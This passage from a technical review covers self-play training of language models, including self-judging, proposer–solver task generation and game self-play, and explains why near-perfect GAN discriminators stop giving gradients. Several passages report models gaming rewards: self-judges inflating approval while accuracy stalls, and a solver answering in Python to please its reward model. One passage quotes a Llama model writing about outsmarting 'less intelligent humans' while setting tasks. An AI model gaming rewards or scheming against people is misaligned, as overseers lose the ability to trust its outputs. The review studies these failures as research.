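The benefit is large for the mid-sized models, modest at 70 billion parameters and absent at 3 billion. Most of it comes from the old rejected answers. Llama 8B reached 25.7% in four rounds using those answers without a future model, and this gave it nearly three quarters of the full improvement over self-rewarding.

### Teams of past versions

Variants of SPIN also draw on earlier stages of training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that SPIN's loss becomes constant, and so cannot guide training, when the reference answer no longer has an advantage over the model's own. *SPACE* (2025) found that SPIN and two variants got worse after peaking, and replaced the loss with one that stayed stable.

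Another problem is that SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the reference answer and the model's own answer. Training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the score of the model's own answer falls further. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that under SPIN the model became steadily less likely to write the reference answers it was supposed to imitate.

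TPAW uses the three most recent versions of the model. All three supply rejected answers, and TPAW computes the new model's score for an answer against each of them, which gives three discriminators instead of one. It then adjusts the loss with two weights. The first multiplies a reference answer's score by six if the new model has become less likely to write that answer, which penalizes the decline. The second gives more weight, on each example, to the discriminator that is worst at separating the reference answer from the rejected one.

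On Llama 3.1 8B, TPAW's best average on an older set of six benchmarks was 66.1, against 64.9 for SPIN and 63.9 for the starting model. On a harder set the figures were 20.8, 19.7 and 17.7. The gains were small and peaked in the third or fourth round. Removing the team hurt performance more than removing either weight. Teams of more than three did slightly worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the low quality of the earliest versions' answers. This is in slight tension with Wang and colleagues' success with the very first version, though their method uses an old answer only when it gets the lowest grade. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reference data still limits TPAW.

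In *DRIFT*, Liao, Song and Lu address the fading contrast between the reference answer and the model's answer in each pair. They remove the words that the two answers share in the same order and train only on the rest. This improved results on dialogue summarisation by up to 16% over earlier methods.

### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

None of these changes improves the judge, but some newer systems train the judging as well as the answering. In *EvoLM* (2026), one model writes a grading rubric for each question and a fixed judge applies it. The rubric writer gets a reward when its rubric leads the judge to rank pairs of the generator's answers correctly. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with a proposer and a solver. Plain self-judging is now used mainly as a baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), for example, a frozen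 copy of the starting model judges each response with a yes or no, which GRPO uses as a reward of 1 or 0.

One objection to all self-judging is that a model that has learned something false will write the false answer and then approve it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) strengthens this objection by noting that judges favour models similar to themselves.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the objection. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the verdicts with DPO. Zhou checked the answers against the true solutions but kept those solutions out of training. To leave plenty of room for error, Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy slipped from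 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the approval rate did not inflate.

Other judges fell for the same errors. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after self-play.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3 4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
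| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

So the blind spot is not specific to one model's weights, and using a judge from another company only partly fixes it. Zhou attributes the problem to judges rating how plausible an answer looks when they can see it. When the same 4-billion-parameter model had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. Training with the stricter judge prevented the problem entirely.

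This result refutes the strong form of the objection, that a model can never correct itself, but the experiment makes self-correction unusually easy. The generator could not write out its reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, while the judge's own solutions to the problems the generator missed were right about 93% of the time. The judge was in effect a much more capable model. If the generator were already reasoning as well as it could, a second attempt by the same model would repeat more of its mistakes.

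Zhou also shows that the gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the generator's error rate. A model that is right 20% of the time can inflate its grades by up to 80 percentage points, and one that is right 84% of the time by at most 16. When Zhou let the models reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

This helps to explain why self-judging does well elsewhere. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge built from the same base model as the generator raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 72.2% to 76.8% in 100 GRPO steps. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The starting model was already right most of the time, so there were fewer errors for the judge to reward. On open-ended medical and scientific questions, *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter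 model learned nearly as much from judging itself as from judges of up to 30 billion parameters. However, Wang and colleagues found that an outside judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as self-judging, while one with 13 billion did clearly better. A blind spot shared by the generator and the judge seems to be a serious danger mainly where the model is usually wrong.

### Self-play on a single problem

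A model can also avoid judging its own answers to a hard problem by practising on easier problems whose answers a computer can check. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) does this for one target problem at a time, after ordinary training has ended. It adds two small sets of trainable parameters to a frozen Qwen3 8B model, one for a proposer and one for a solver.

The proposer sees the target, a programming problem, together with some earlier practice problems and how often the solver managed them. It writes a short program first, and then a problem statement and test inputs to match. Running the program on those inputs supplies the correct outputs. The solver, which never sees the program, earns a reward of 1 if its solution passes every test and 0 otherwise. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

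reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½|

This peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and falls to 0 when the solver always or never succeeds. GRPO trains both roles.

One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. The practice problems build up to this. The first is to find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list, and the next is to count how many numbers each divisor divides. The last is to find each number's largest divisor that divides at least K numbers in the list, which is nearly the solution to the target.

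Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on recent competition problems that Qwen3 8B solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. With no verifier for the target, practice raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, mostly within the first ten training steps. Practice was the best method on average at every verifier strength they tried. Choosing the program whose behaviour was most common among the samples did slightly better when the right program was already the most common, but much worse when the right program was only the second most common.

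A computer runs the tests, so the solver can't earn a reward with an answer that only looks right. The model's blind spots can still affect which practice problems it writes. Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that the proposer may drift towards problems that earn it rewards without helping with the target. The average gain was close to zero on targets that the original model solved less than 10% of the time.

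## Models that set their own tasks

Test-Time Self-Play trains a proposer and a solver for one target problem at a time. Other systems use the same two roles for general training, with no target problem and often no human-written problems. The solver's reward is simple when a program can check answers, so much of the design work goes into the proposer's reward, which has to favour tasks the solver can learn from.

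### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built tasks out of short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the output the program returns. One program in the paper finds the length of the longest stretch of a list that contains at most k different values. For the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and k = 2, the output is 4.

Each task hides the output, the input or the program, and the solver has to work out the hidden part. If the output is hidden, the solver predicts it by following the program step by step. If the input is hidden, the solver has to find one that makes the program return 4, and any such input is correct, including four 1s with k = 1. If the program is hidden, the solver has to write one from a short description and some examples, and it must also work on examples the solver has not seen.

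For the first kind of task, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads six earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the task eight times. Its share of right answers, s, measures how hard the task is.
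4. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on s.
5. A policy gradient updates the model's single set of parameters on the rewards from both roles.

The proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own task, because a computer can run the program and find the exact output almost at once. Predicting that output by reasoning can take many steps. In Gwern's terms, the improvement comes from computation. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest.

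The proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The proposer receives no reward if the solver fails all eight attempts or succeeds in all eight. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a rate of 0.25 gives 0.75 and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for a task that the solver completes only once in eight attempts.

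However, very hard tasks earn little reward on average, because the reward drops to zero when all eight attempts fail. If the solver succeeds on each attempt with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26% and is only 0.07 when p is 1%.

Zhao and colleagues trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Their main result is for the 7-billion-parameter coding version, whose average over mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Mathematics improved by 15.2 points and coding by 5.0, although every training task was about code. The best comparison model started from the plain version of Qwen2.5 7B, learned from 57,000 curated problems and scored 48.6. Absolute Zero rose from 39.8 to 46.8 from the same starting point, so training on the curated problems gave the better result.

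Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the plain model scores 46.7. Self-play improved the model about as much as ordinary tuning did, but without the million or so examples that Alibaba used. This may mean that self-play mostly brought out abilities the model had acquired in pretraining.

Training the proposer contributed fairly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for tasks, the plain version reached 45.4, achieving 80% of the gain from full training. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points, about twice the loss from leaving the proposer untrained. Variety in the tasks seems to have mattered more than carefully adjusted difficulty.

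The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The pretrained model, the interpreter and the prompts come from outside the loop. The prompts include an instruction to write puzzles hard enough for an IQ test.

Zhao and colleagues also saw worrying reasoning from a Llama 3.1 8B model that they trained in the same way. While inventing a task at step 132, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment", report several like it, and conclude that such training still needs human oversight.

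The sentence is less alarming in context, because the prompt had asked for a puzzle that would challenge a "test subject", and the model went on to plan a confusing program. It is still a reason for caution, because nobody reviews the tasks in such a loop, and the role that sets them gets a higher reward when the role that solves them fails more often.

### Games as tasks

SPIRAL is the first of three systems whose papers have Bo Liu as first author. The second is SPICE, and the third is SPADE, which came up earlier. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model plays noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Without a proposer, the opponent's moves set the problem, and the opponent improves along with the model, as in AlphaZero. The games are zero-sum, meaning one player wins what the other loses. The rules decide the result, and a policy gradient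 applies it to every move.

The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a single baseline would reward the model for going first. SPIRAL instead uses a separate running average as the baseline for each role in each game. With these separate averages, the model's score on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 44% to 47%. Without them, the score fell to 40%, and the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

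Qwen3 4B Base trained only on games it played against itself, but its average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Fine-tuning it instead on 25,000 games played by the much larger Qwen3 32B raised the average to 39.7. The only outside inputs to self-play were the games' rules and the software that runs them.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model won no games at step 16 and 62.5% of games at step 384. Its reasoning improved less than with self-play, where its win rate stayed between 50% and 52%. Both runs used the game rules to score results without error, so the difference came from the opponent and not from the accuracy of the evaluator.

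It is less clear why games should help with mathematics. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the transcripts but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are compatible with transfer, but they don't show that the games caused the improvement.

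Part of the gain may come from simply learning to give orderly answers. Before training, the base model played noughts and crosses worse than a player choosing random moves. Models that had already had more training also gained much less from SPIRAL. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek gained 1.4.

### Questions from hidden documents

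When a model sets its own questions, the proposer and the solver have the same information. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer an advantage by supplying it with passages from 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from a passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. A program then compares the two answers.

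One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it generated one about an alien planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses. The task was to find the distance to the star, given the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away. The answer, about 150 million kilometres, was in the passage, but finding it without the passage takes several steps.

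SPICE raised Qwen3 4B Base's average score on 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9, a gain of 9.1 points. When Liu and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same model, the average rose by 4.9 points. R-Zero, which has neither documents nor an interpreter, raised it by 3.7. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

They also tried a more capable question writer, a fixed Qwen3 32B model, and trained only the solver. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 43.0, a little less than when it wrote its own questions. A stronger question writer therefore isn't automatically better. However, the larger model could not adapt as the solver improved, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its ability from the effect of keeping it fixed.

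Drawing tasks from documents extends self-play well beyond code, but a document is a weaker check than an interpreter. The reference answer is reliable only if the proposer reads the passage correctly and writes a question with only one answer. If the proposer misreads the passage, training rewards the solver for matching a wrong answer.

### Instructions without an exact checker

Many requests have no correct answer to compare with. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write instructions and then follow them, while a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the responses. The solver tries to raise this score and the proposer tries to lower it:

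proposer's reward = −(average score of the solver's responses)

Kuba and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original model. The baseline is about a third rather than a half, because ties count separately and the original model wins about a third of comparisons with itself. Self-play reached 40.6%, and ordinary GRPO on an existing collection of instructions reached 40.9%. Self-play after GRPO raised the figure to 43.1%, which suggests that self-play can further improve a model that has finished training on prepared instructions.

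Self-play after GRPO raised the win rate from 28.7% to 46.3% on one set of conversational requests, but performance fell on another set made up of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the proposer's instructions were too uniform in style.

The method needs no prepared instructions, but it depends heavily on its reward model, which other researchers trained on a large collection of preferences. With an older reward model, the solver learned to hack the reward by answering most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. Some runs ended in what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense".

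To address this, they added a second score to both roles' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange on seven points, including whether the instruction is clear and the response is useful. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the proposer also benefits from a good exchange. Without the second score, self-play after GRPO lowered the win rate from 40.9% to 40.0%.

### Theorems and a proof checker

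Formal mathematics also offers an exact evaluator. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so guessing the right conclusion is not enough. Dong and Ma used this checking in their 2025 Self-play Theorem Prover (STP). One role, the conjecturer, writes new theorem statements, and the other, the prover, tries to prove them. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the conjectures are meant to lie just beyond the prover's current ability, and the prover works on them alongside its original training theorems. It learns by expert iteration, which alternates between generating proofs and training on the successful ones.

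In Absolute Zero, every program that passes the checks has an output, but a conjecture may be false. A failed proof attempt is therefore not enough to tell whether a conjecture is false or just very hard to prove. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes STP's conjecturer as training to write statements that the current prover can barely prove. This avoids the problem, since a single accepted proof establishes that the statement is true.

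STP takes its proof checker, pretrained model and original theorems from outside the self-play loop. The checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the original theorems are diverse, and that the changing mix of conjectures can make training unstable.

### Too easy or impossible

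The proposer's reward is supposed to keep tasks at a useful level of difficulty, but tasks can drift towards the trivial or the impossible.

Zhao and colleagues ran into the first problem in a variant of Absolute Zero that they later abandoned. They required some new programs to use earlier ones, hoping the tasks would get progressively harder. The model often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result, so that f(g(x)) = g(x), and the new task was no harder than the old one.

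Tasks also become too easy if the proposer stops learning. In SPICE, Liu and colleagues froze the proposer at step 200 and tested later versions of the solver on the frozen proposer's questions. The solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85%. When they froze the solver instead, its success rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later versions of the proposer.

Language Self-Play shows the opposite drift. After 500 training steps, the proposer produced a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to project-based learning. After 1,000 steps, it produced a request for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, the task was to create a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses described the last two tasks as extremely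 difficult, if not impossible, but still gave improvised answers. Such difficult tasks are consistent with the proposer's reward, which rises as the solver's score falls.

The table compares three proposer rewards. The SPICE reward depends on the variance of the solver's results, which is s(1 − s) and is highest when half the attempts succeed. The last column applies the Language Self-Play formula to answers that score 1 or 0.

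| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | SPICE | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.82 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | −1 |

The reward in the last column is highest for an impossible task. The other two rewards give such a task little or nothing, but they differ in which solvable tasks they reward most.

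Liu and colleagues compared several of these rewards within SPICE on Qwen3 4B Base. The Absolute Zero reward gave an average score of 40.7, and a flat reward for any task that the solver got right sometimes but not always gave 41.4. R-Zero's reward, which is highest when half the solver's answers agree with its most common one, gave 43.6. The variance reward gave 44.9. Rewarding tasks that the solver gets right about half the time therefore seems to work better than rewarding tasks it rarely gets right, though this is a single comparison on one small model.

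Even the variance reward can favour impossible tasks, because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish a hard question from one that the solver can only guess at. Some SPICE questions are multiple choice with four options, so a solver that guesses at random will be right about a quarter of the time. With eight random guesses per question, the proposer's reward averages about 0.68 out of 1.

SPADE tackles this problem with hints. Its proposer adds a short hint to each environment, and the solver tries the environment both with and without it. Liu and colleagues base part of the proposer's reward on the difference:

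hint reward = average result with the hint − average result without it

The hint adds nothing, and the reward is zero, if the solver already succeeds without it or if the task is impossible. In one environment, the solver's average result rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it, which earned the full reward. Absolute Zero would have given that task no reward, because the solver never succeeded without the hint.

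Zhao and colleagues had found something similar by accident. They removed the comments from proposed programs to make the tasks harder, and performance dropped. One explanation they offer is that the comments had served as hints, making some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

Because SPADE's proposer also writes the hints, it could cheat by moving necessary information from the task to the hint. The prompt forbids hints that reveal the exact answer, and a second part of the reward, weighted at 60%, favours environments where the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time without help. Even so, late in the main run only about a third of the environments had a win rate between 20% and 80%.

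Other systems from 2026 change what counts as a useful task:

- *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the proposer write optimisation problems with accompanying code. It multiplies scores for validity, correctness and structure, so an invalid problem earns zero however well it does otherwise. The structure score depends on the problems that the solver currently finds moderately difficult, and the system updates these after each round. This keeps the proposer from raising the difficulty simply by making problems bigger.
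- *Explorer-Zero* (2026) is for long tasks. It rewards the solver for individual subtasks, so an attempt that fails overall can still provide a training signal.
- *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task moves the solver. This is close to the idea that Cowsik and colleagues used for self-play from zero data.

In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), removing the filter that blocks invalid tasks led to irreversible collapse under every reward design. A proposer can also find the right difficulty but then keep writing the same task. In SPADE, Liu and colleagues measured the variety of environments on a scale where 1 means they are all different. Variety was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without them.

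### How small the models are

Most of these experiments used small models. Language Self-Play used one with 3 billion parameters, SPICE and SPIRAL used models with up to 8 billion, and Absolute Zero used models with up to 14 billion. SPADE's largest model has 30 billion, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token. By comparison, the theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion.

The table gives each method's gain in average benchmark score, in points, for Qwen models of different sizes.

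| Method | 3–4 billion | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (coding models) | 5.7 | 10.2 | 13.2 | – |
| SPIRAL | 10.5 | 10.1 | – | – |
| SPICE | 9.1 | 5.7 | – | – |
| SPADE | 5.2 | 5.7 | – | 8.1 |

The methods used different benchmarks and different versions of Qwen, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Gains grew with model size in Absolute Zero and SPADE, stayed about level in SPIRAL and shrank in SPICE. A larger model can write better tasks, but it also starts with a higher score and may have less room to improve. Size isn't the only factor, since Absolute Zero improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 3.2 points, less than a third of its gain on the Qwen coding model of nearly the same size.

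## Why a near-perfect discriminator stops teaching the generator

A proposer that sets only impossible tasks gives the solver nothing to learn from, because every attempt earns the same score. Researchers had met a similar problem years earlier in generative adversarial networks (GANs), used mainly to produce images. In a GAN, the generator's learning can stall because the discriminator becomes too good at telling generated images from real ones.

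### The adversarial game

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GANs, compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In this analogy, competition improves both until the fake notes look exactly like real ones.

The generator G is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). New random numbers give a new image, so the network defines a whole distribution of images. The discriminator D is a second network. It takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is a real image from the training data. Both networks train on the same quantity:

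V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Neither logarithm can exceed 0, so V reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator gives 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. If the discriminator always returns ½, V is 2 log ½, or about −1.39. The generator can't affect the first average, which covers only real images, so it lowers V by producing images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

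The two networks take turns, and Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator update for each generator update. During the generator's turn the discriminator stays fixed, and the computer works backwards through it using the chain rule:

generator's gradient = average of (slope of log(1 − D) as the image changes) × (slope of the image as G's parameters change)

In reinforcement learning, a policy gradient uses only the score an answer received. A GAN's generator also receives the slope of the score, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes. For every pixel, the slope shows whether a slightly brighter or darker value would raise the score. This is much more information than a single number, but if the slope is zero, so is the generator's update.

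### The best possible discriminator

Keep the generator fixed, and let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probability densities of image x in the real data and in the generator's output. The contribution of x to V is then

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))

An unrestricted discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each image. The best choice is the one at which the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero:

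p_data(x) / D(x) = p_gen(x) / (1 − D(x))

Solving for D(x) gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If an image is three times as likely in the real data as in the generator's output, D* is 0.75. If the generator never produces it, D* is 1.

To find out what the generator minimises against this discriminator, let m(x) be the average of p_data(x) and p_gen(x). Then D* = ½ p_data/m and 1 − D* = ½ p_gen/m. Putting these into V gives

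V = average of log(p_data/m) over real images + average of log(p_gen/m) over generated images − 2 log 2

Each of these averages is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it measures how far the distribution p is from q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the two:

JSD = ½ KL(p_data‖m) + ½ KL(p_gen‖m)

So V = 2 JSD − 2 log 2, and a generator facing the optimal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence measures how far the real and generated distributions are, on average, from an even mixture of the two. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. Suppose images vary only in the animal they show. If 80% of real images show cats and 20% dogs, while the generator produces equal numbers of each, the divergence is 0.05.

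Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) reported in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that, in practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better. Earlier theory had suggested that a stronger discriminator should help. Goodfellow and colleagues had proved that the generated distribution would converge to the real one if the discriminator reached its optimum before every generator update. Their proof assumes that updates can change the distribution directly, and not only through a network's parameters.

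### Thin sets and flat discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation of this starts from the claim that real images fill only a very thin part of the space of possible images. If a computer chooses every pixel at random, it produces static and practically never a picture of a dog or a face.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tried to measure how thin the set of real images is. Each image they used from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 150,528 pixel values, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. They estimated that the images vary along only 26 to 43 dimensions. They based this on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line but quadruples it on a flat sheet. To check the method, they applied it to images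 from a GAN with only 10 inputs free to vary, and the estimate was about 10.

This supports the first step of the argument, but the method depends on the images lying on or near a thin set, an assumption that Pope and colleagues acknowledge is controversial.

Generated images are thin for a simpler reason. The GAN in that check normally turns 128 random numbers into 49,152 pixel values, so its images can vary in at most 128 independent ways. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that this limit holds for the layers of an ordinary neural network. The proof was needed because some mathematical functions break the limit, such as a curve that twists so much that it fills a whole square.

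Two thin sets hardly ever overlap. Two lines placed at random in a room will almost certainly miss each other, and two sheets that cross meet only along a curve, which has no area. Sets of d₁ and d₂ dimensions in a space of n dimensions generally meet in a set of d₁ + d₂ − n dimensions, or not at all if this number is negative. For sets of 43 and 128 dimensions in a space of 49,152 dimensions, the number is −48,981, so they would almost certainly not meet.

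Training pulls the generated images towards the real ones rather than placing them at random, but Arjovsky and Bottou argue that exact alignment between the two sets is fragile. Shifting both sets at random, by however little, destroys it with probability 1. This doesn't prove that training could never align them exactly, but it makes it much more plausible that they end up close together than that they coincide.

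If the sets of real and generated images don't overlap, a perfect discriminator exists. Suppose each image is a single number, with real ones between 0 and 1 and generated ones between 4 and 5. A perfect discriminator can return 1 for everything up to 2, fall smoothly to 0 between 2 and 3, and return 0 from there on. A generated sample at 4.5 then gets 0, as do samples at 4.4 and 4.6, so the generator gets no signal to move its samples down towards the real data.

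Arjovsky and Bottou's Theorem 2.1 generalises this construction to any two closed, bounded sets that don't touch. The discriminator is constant within a third of the gap around each set and changes only between those regions. Theorem 2.2 extends the result to thin sets that cross, which works because the crossing is so small that a sample has zero probability of landing on it.

Any smooth discriminator that gives exactly 0 to every generated image has this flatness. The lowest value that D can return is 0, and a smooth function has zero slope wherever it reaches its minimum. The gradient that D passes back to the generator is therefore zero.

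The Jensen–Shannon divergence is flat as well. By Theorem 2.3, it equals log 2 for any two thin sets that don't align, however close they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the smallest example, in which the real data is always the number 0 and the generator always produces the number t. The divergence is log 2 for any nonzero t, however small, and 0 when t is 0. A generator can therefore improve its images until they look almost perfect without lowering the divergence.

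### How small the gradient gets

A real discriminator never quite reaches 0. It computes a score a, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, D = 1 / (1 + e^−a). With this formula, log(1 − D) equals −log(1 + e^a), and its slope with respect to a has size D. The more confidently the discriminator rejects an image, the less the loss responds to a change in the score:

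- At a = 0, the discriminator is undecided and the slope is 0.5.
- At a = −5, it is 0.0067.
- At a = −10, it is about 0.000045, some 11,000 times smaller than at 0.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed this saturation. They wrote that early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator can reject them with high confidence.

The slope of the loss with respect to the image is D times the slope of the score, so a steeper score can offset some of the lost signal. At a = −10, the score would have to be 11,000 times steeper to offset all of it.

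A discriminator can saturate even when the real and generated distributions overlap. Suppose the real data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator's output has the same shape but a different mean. The two distributions overlap everywhere on the number line. If the generator's mean is 1, the optimal discriminator gives a number at the centre of the generator's distribution a 0.38 probability of being real, and the gradient there has size 0.38. If the mean is 10, the gradient at the centre is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The discriminator is optimal in both cases, but an *optimal* discriminator is not necessarily a *perfect* one. It stops providing a usable gradient only where it can separate nearly all the samples.

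The theorems about perfect discriminators assume that real images form a thin set, which is disputed. The theorems no longer apply if a little random noise is added to every image, because both distributions then fill the whole space. But *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) points out that with only a little noise, so little probability lies between the two sets that the discriminator can still form a sharp boundary there. The argument therefore depends less on real images forming an exactly thin set than the theorems suggest.

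Arjovsky and Bottou's Theorem 2.4 covers discriminators that are close to the perfect one:

size of generator's gradient < M × ε / (1 − ε)

Here ε bounds the distance between the discriminator D and the perfect discriminator D*. That distance is the largest value, over all possible images, of the absolute difference between their outputs plus the size of the difference between their slopes. M bounds how strongly the generated images respond to changes in the generator's parameters, measured as a root mean square over the random inputs.

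The proof starts from the fact that D* and its slope are both zero at every generated image. So D and the size of its slope are both less than ε there, and 1 − D is more than 1 − ε. The size of the slope of log(1 − D) is the size of D's slope divided by 1 − D, so it is less than ε/(1 − ε). The chain rule multiplies this by how much the image changes when the generator's parameters change, which M limits.

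The gradient approaches zero as ε approaches zero. It can be as large as M when ε = 0.5, but it must be below about 0.11 M when ε = 0.1 and below about 0.001 M when ε = 0.001.

The condition is stricter than perfect accuracy. A discriminator that gives 0.6 to every real image and 0.4 to every generated one classifies all of them correctly, but its ε is at least 0.4, so the theorem's upper bound on the gradient is at least two thirds of M. If a discriminator gives values very near 0 to all the generated images but has a steep slope around them, its ε is also large, and the theorem doesn't rule out a useful gradient.

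### The frozen-generator experiment

To measure the effect, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a widely used GAN design for images, and kept copies of the generator after 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data). They froze each copy and trained a fresh discriminator against it.

The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Its error approached zero even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images were already remarkably good. The gradient the generator would have received shrank by a factor of up to 100,000 within 4,000 steps.

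The experiment shows that the gradient vanishes, but it is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation. If the two distributions overlapped substantially, the best achievable error would be 2 log 2 − 2 JSD, which is above zero. Arjovsky and Bottou took the error's continuing fall as a sign that the divergence was at its maximum. However, a finite training set can have a similar effect. In an example from *The Minimax Principle II*, a course text on deep learning theory, two sets of d³ points come from the same d-dimensional normal distribution, yet a network somewhat larger than d³ can tell them apart. The correct output for every point is ½, so the network has learned the particular points, not a difference between their sources.

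The discriminator also has a harder time getting ahead in ordinary training than in this experiment, because the generator is not frozen but changes after every few discriminator updates. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that the discriminator cannot stay optimal if both networks have the same learning rate and the number of discriminator updates per generator update is fixed. The 4,000 steps show what happens when the discriminator gets far ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

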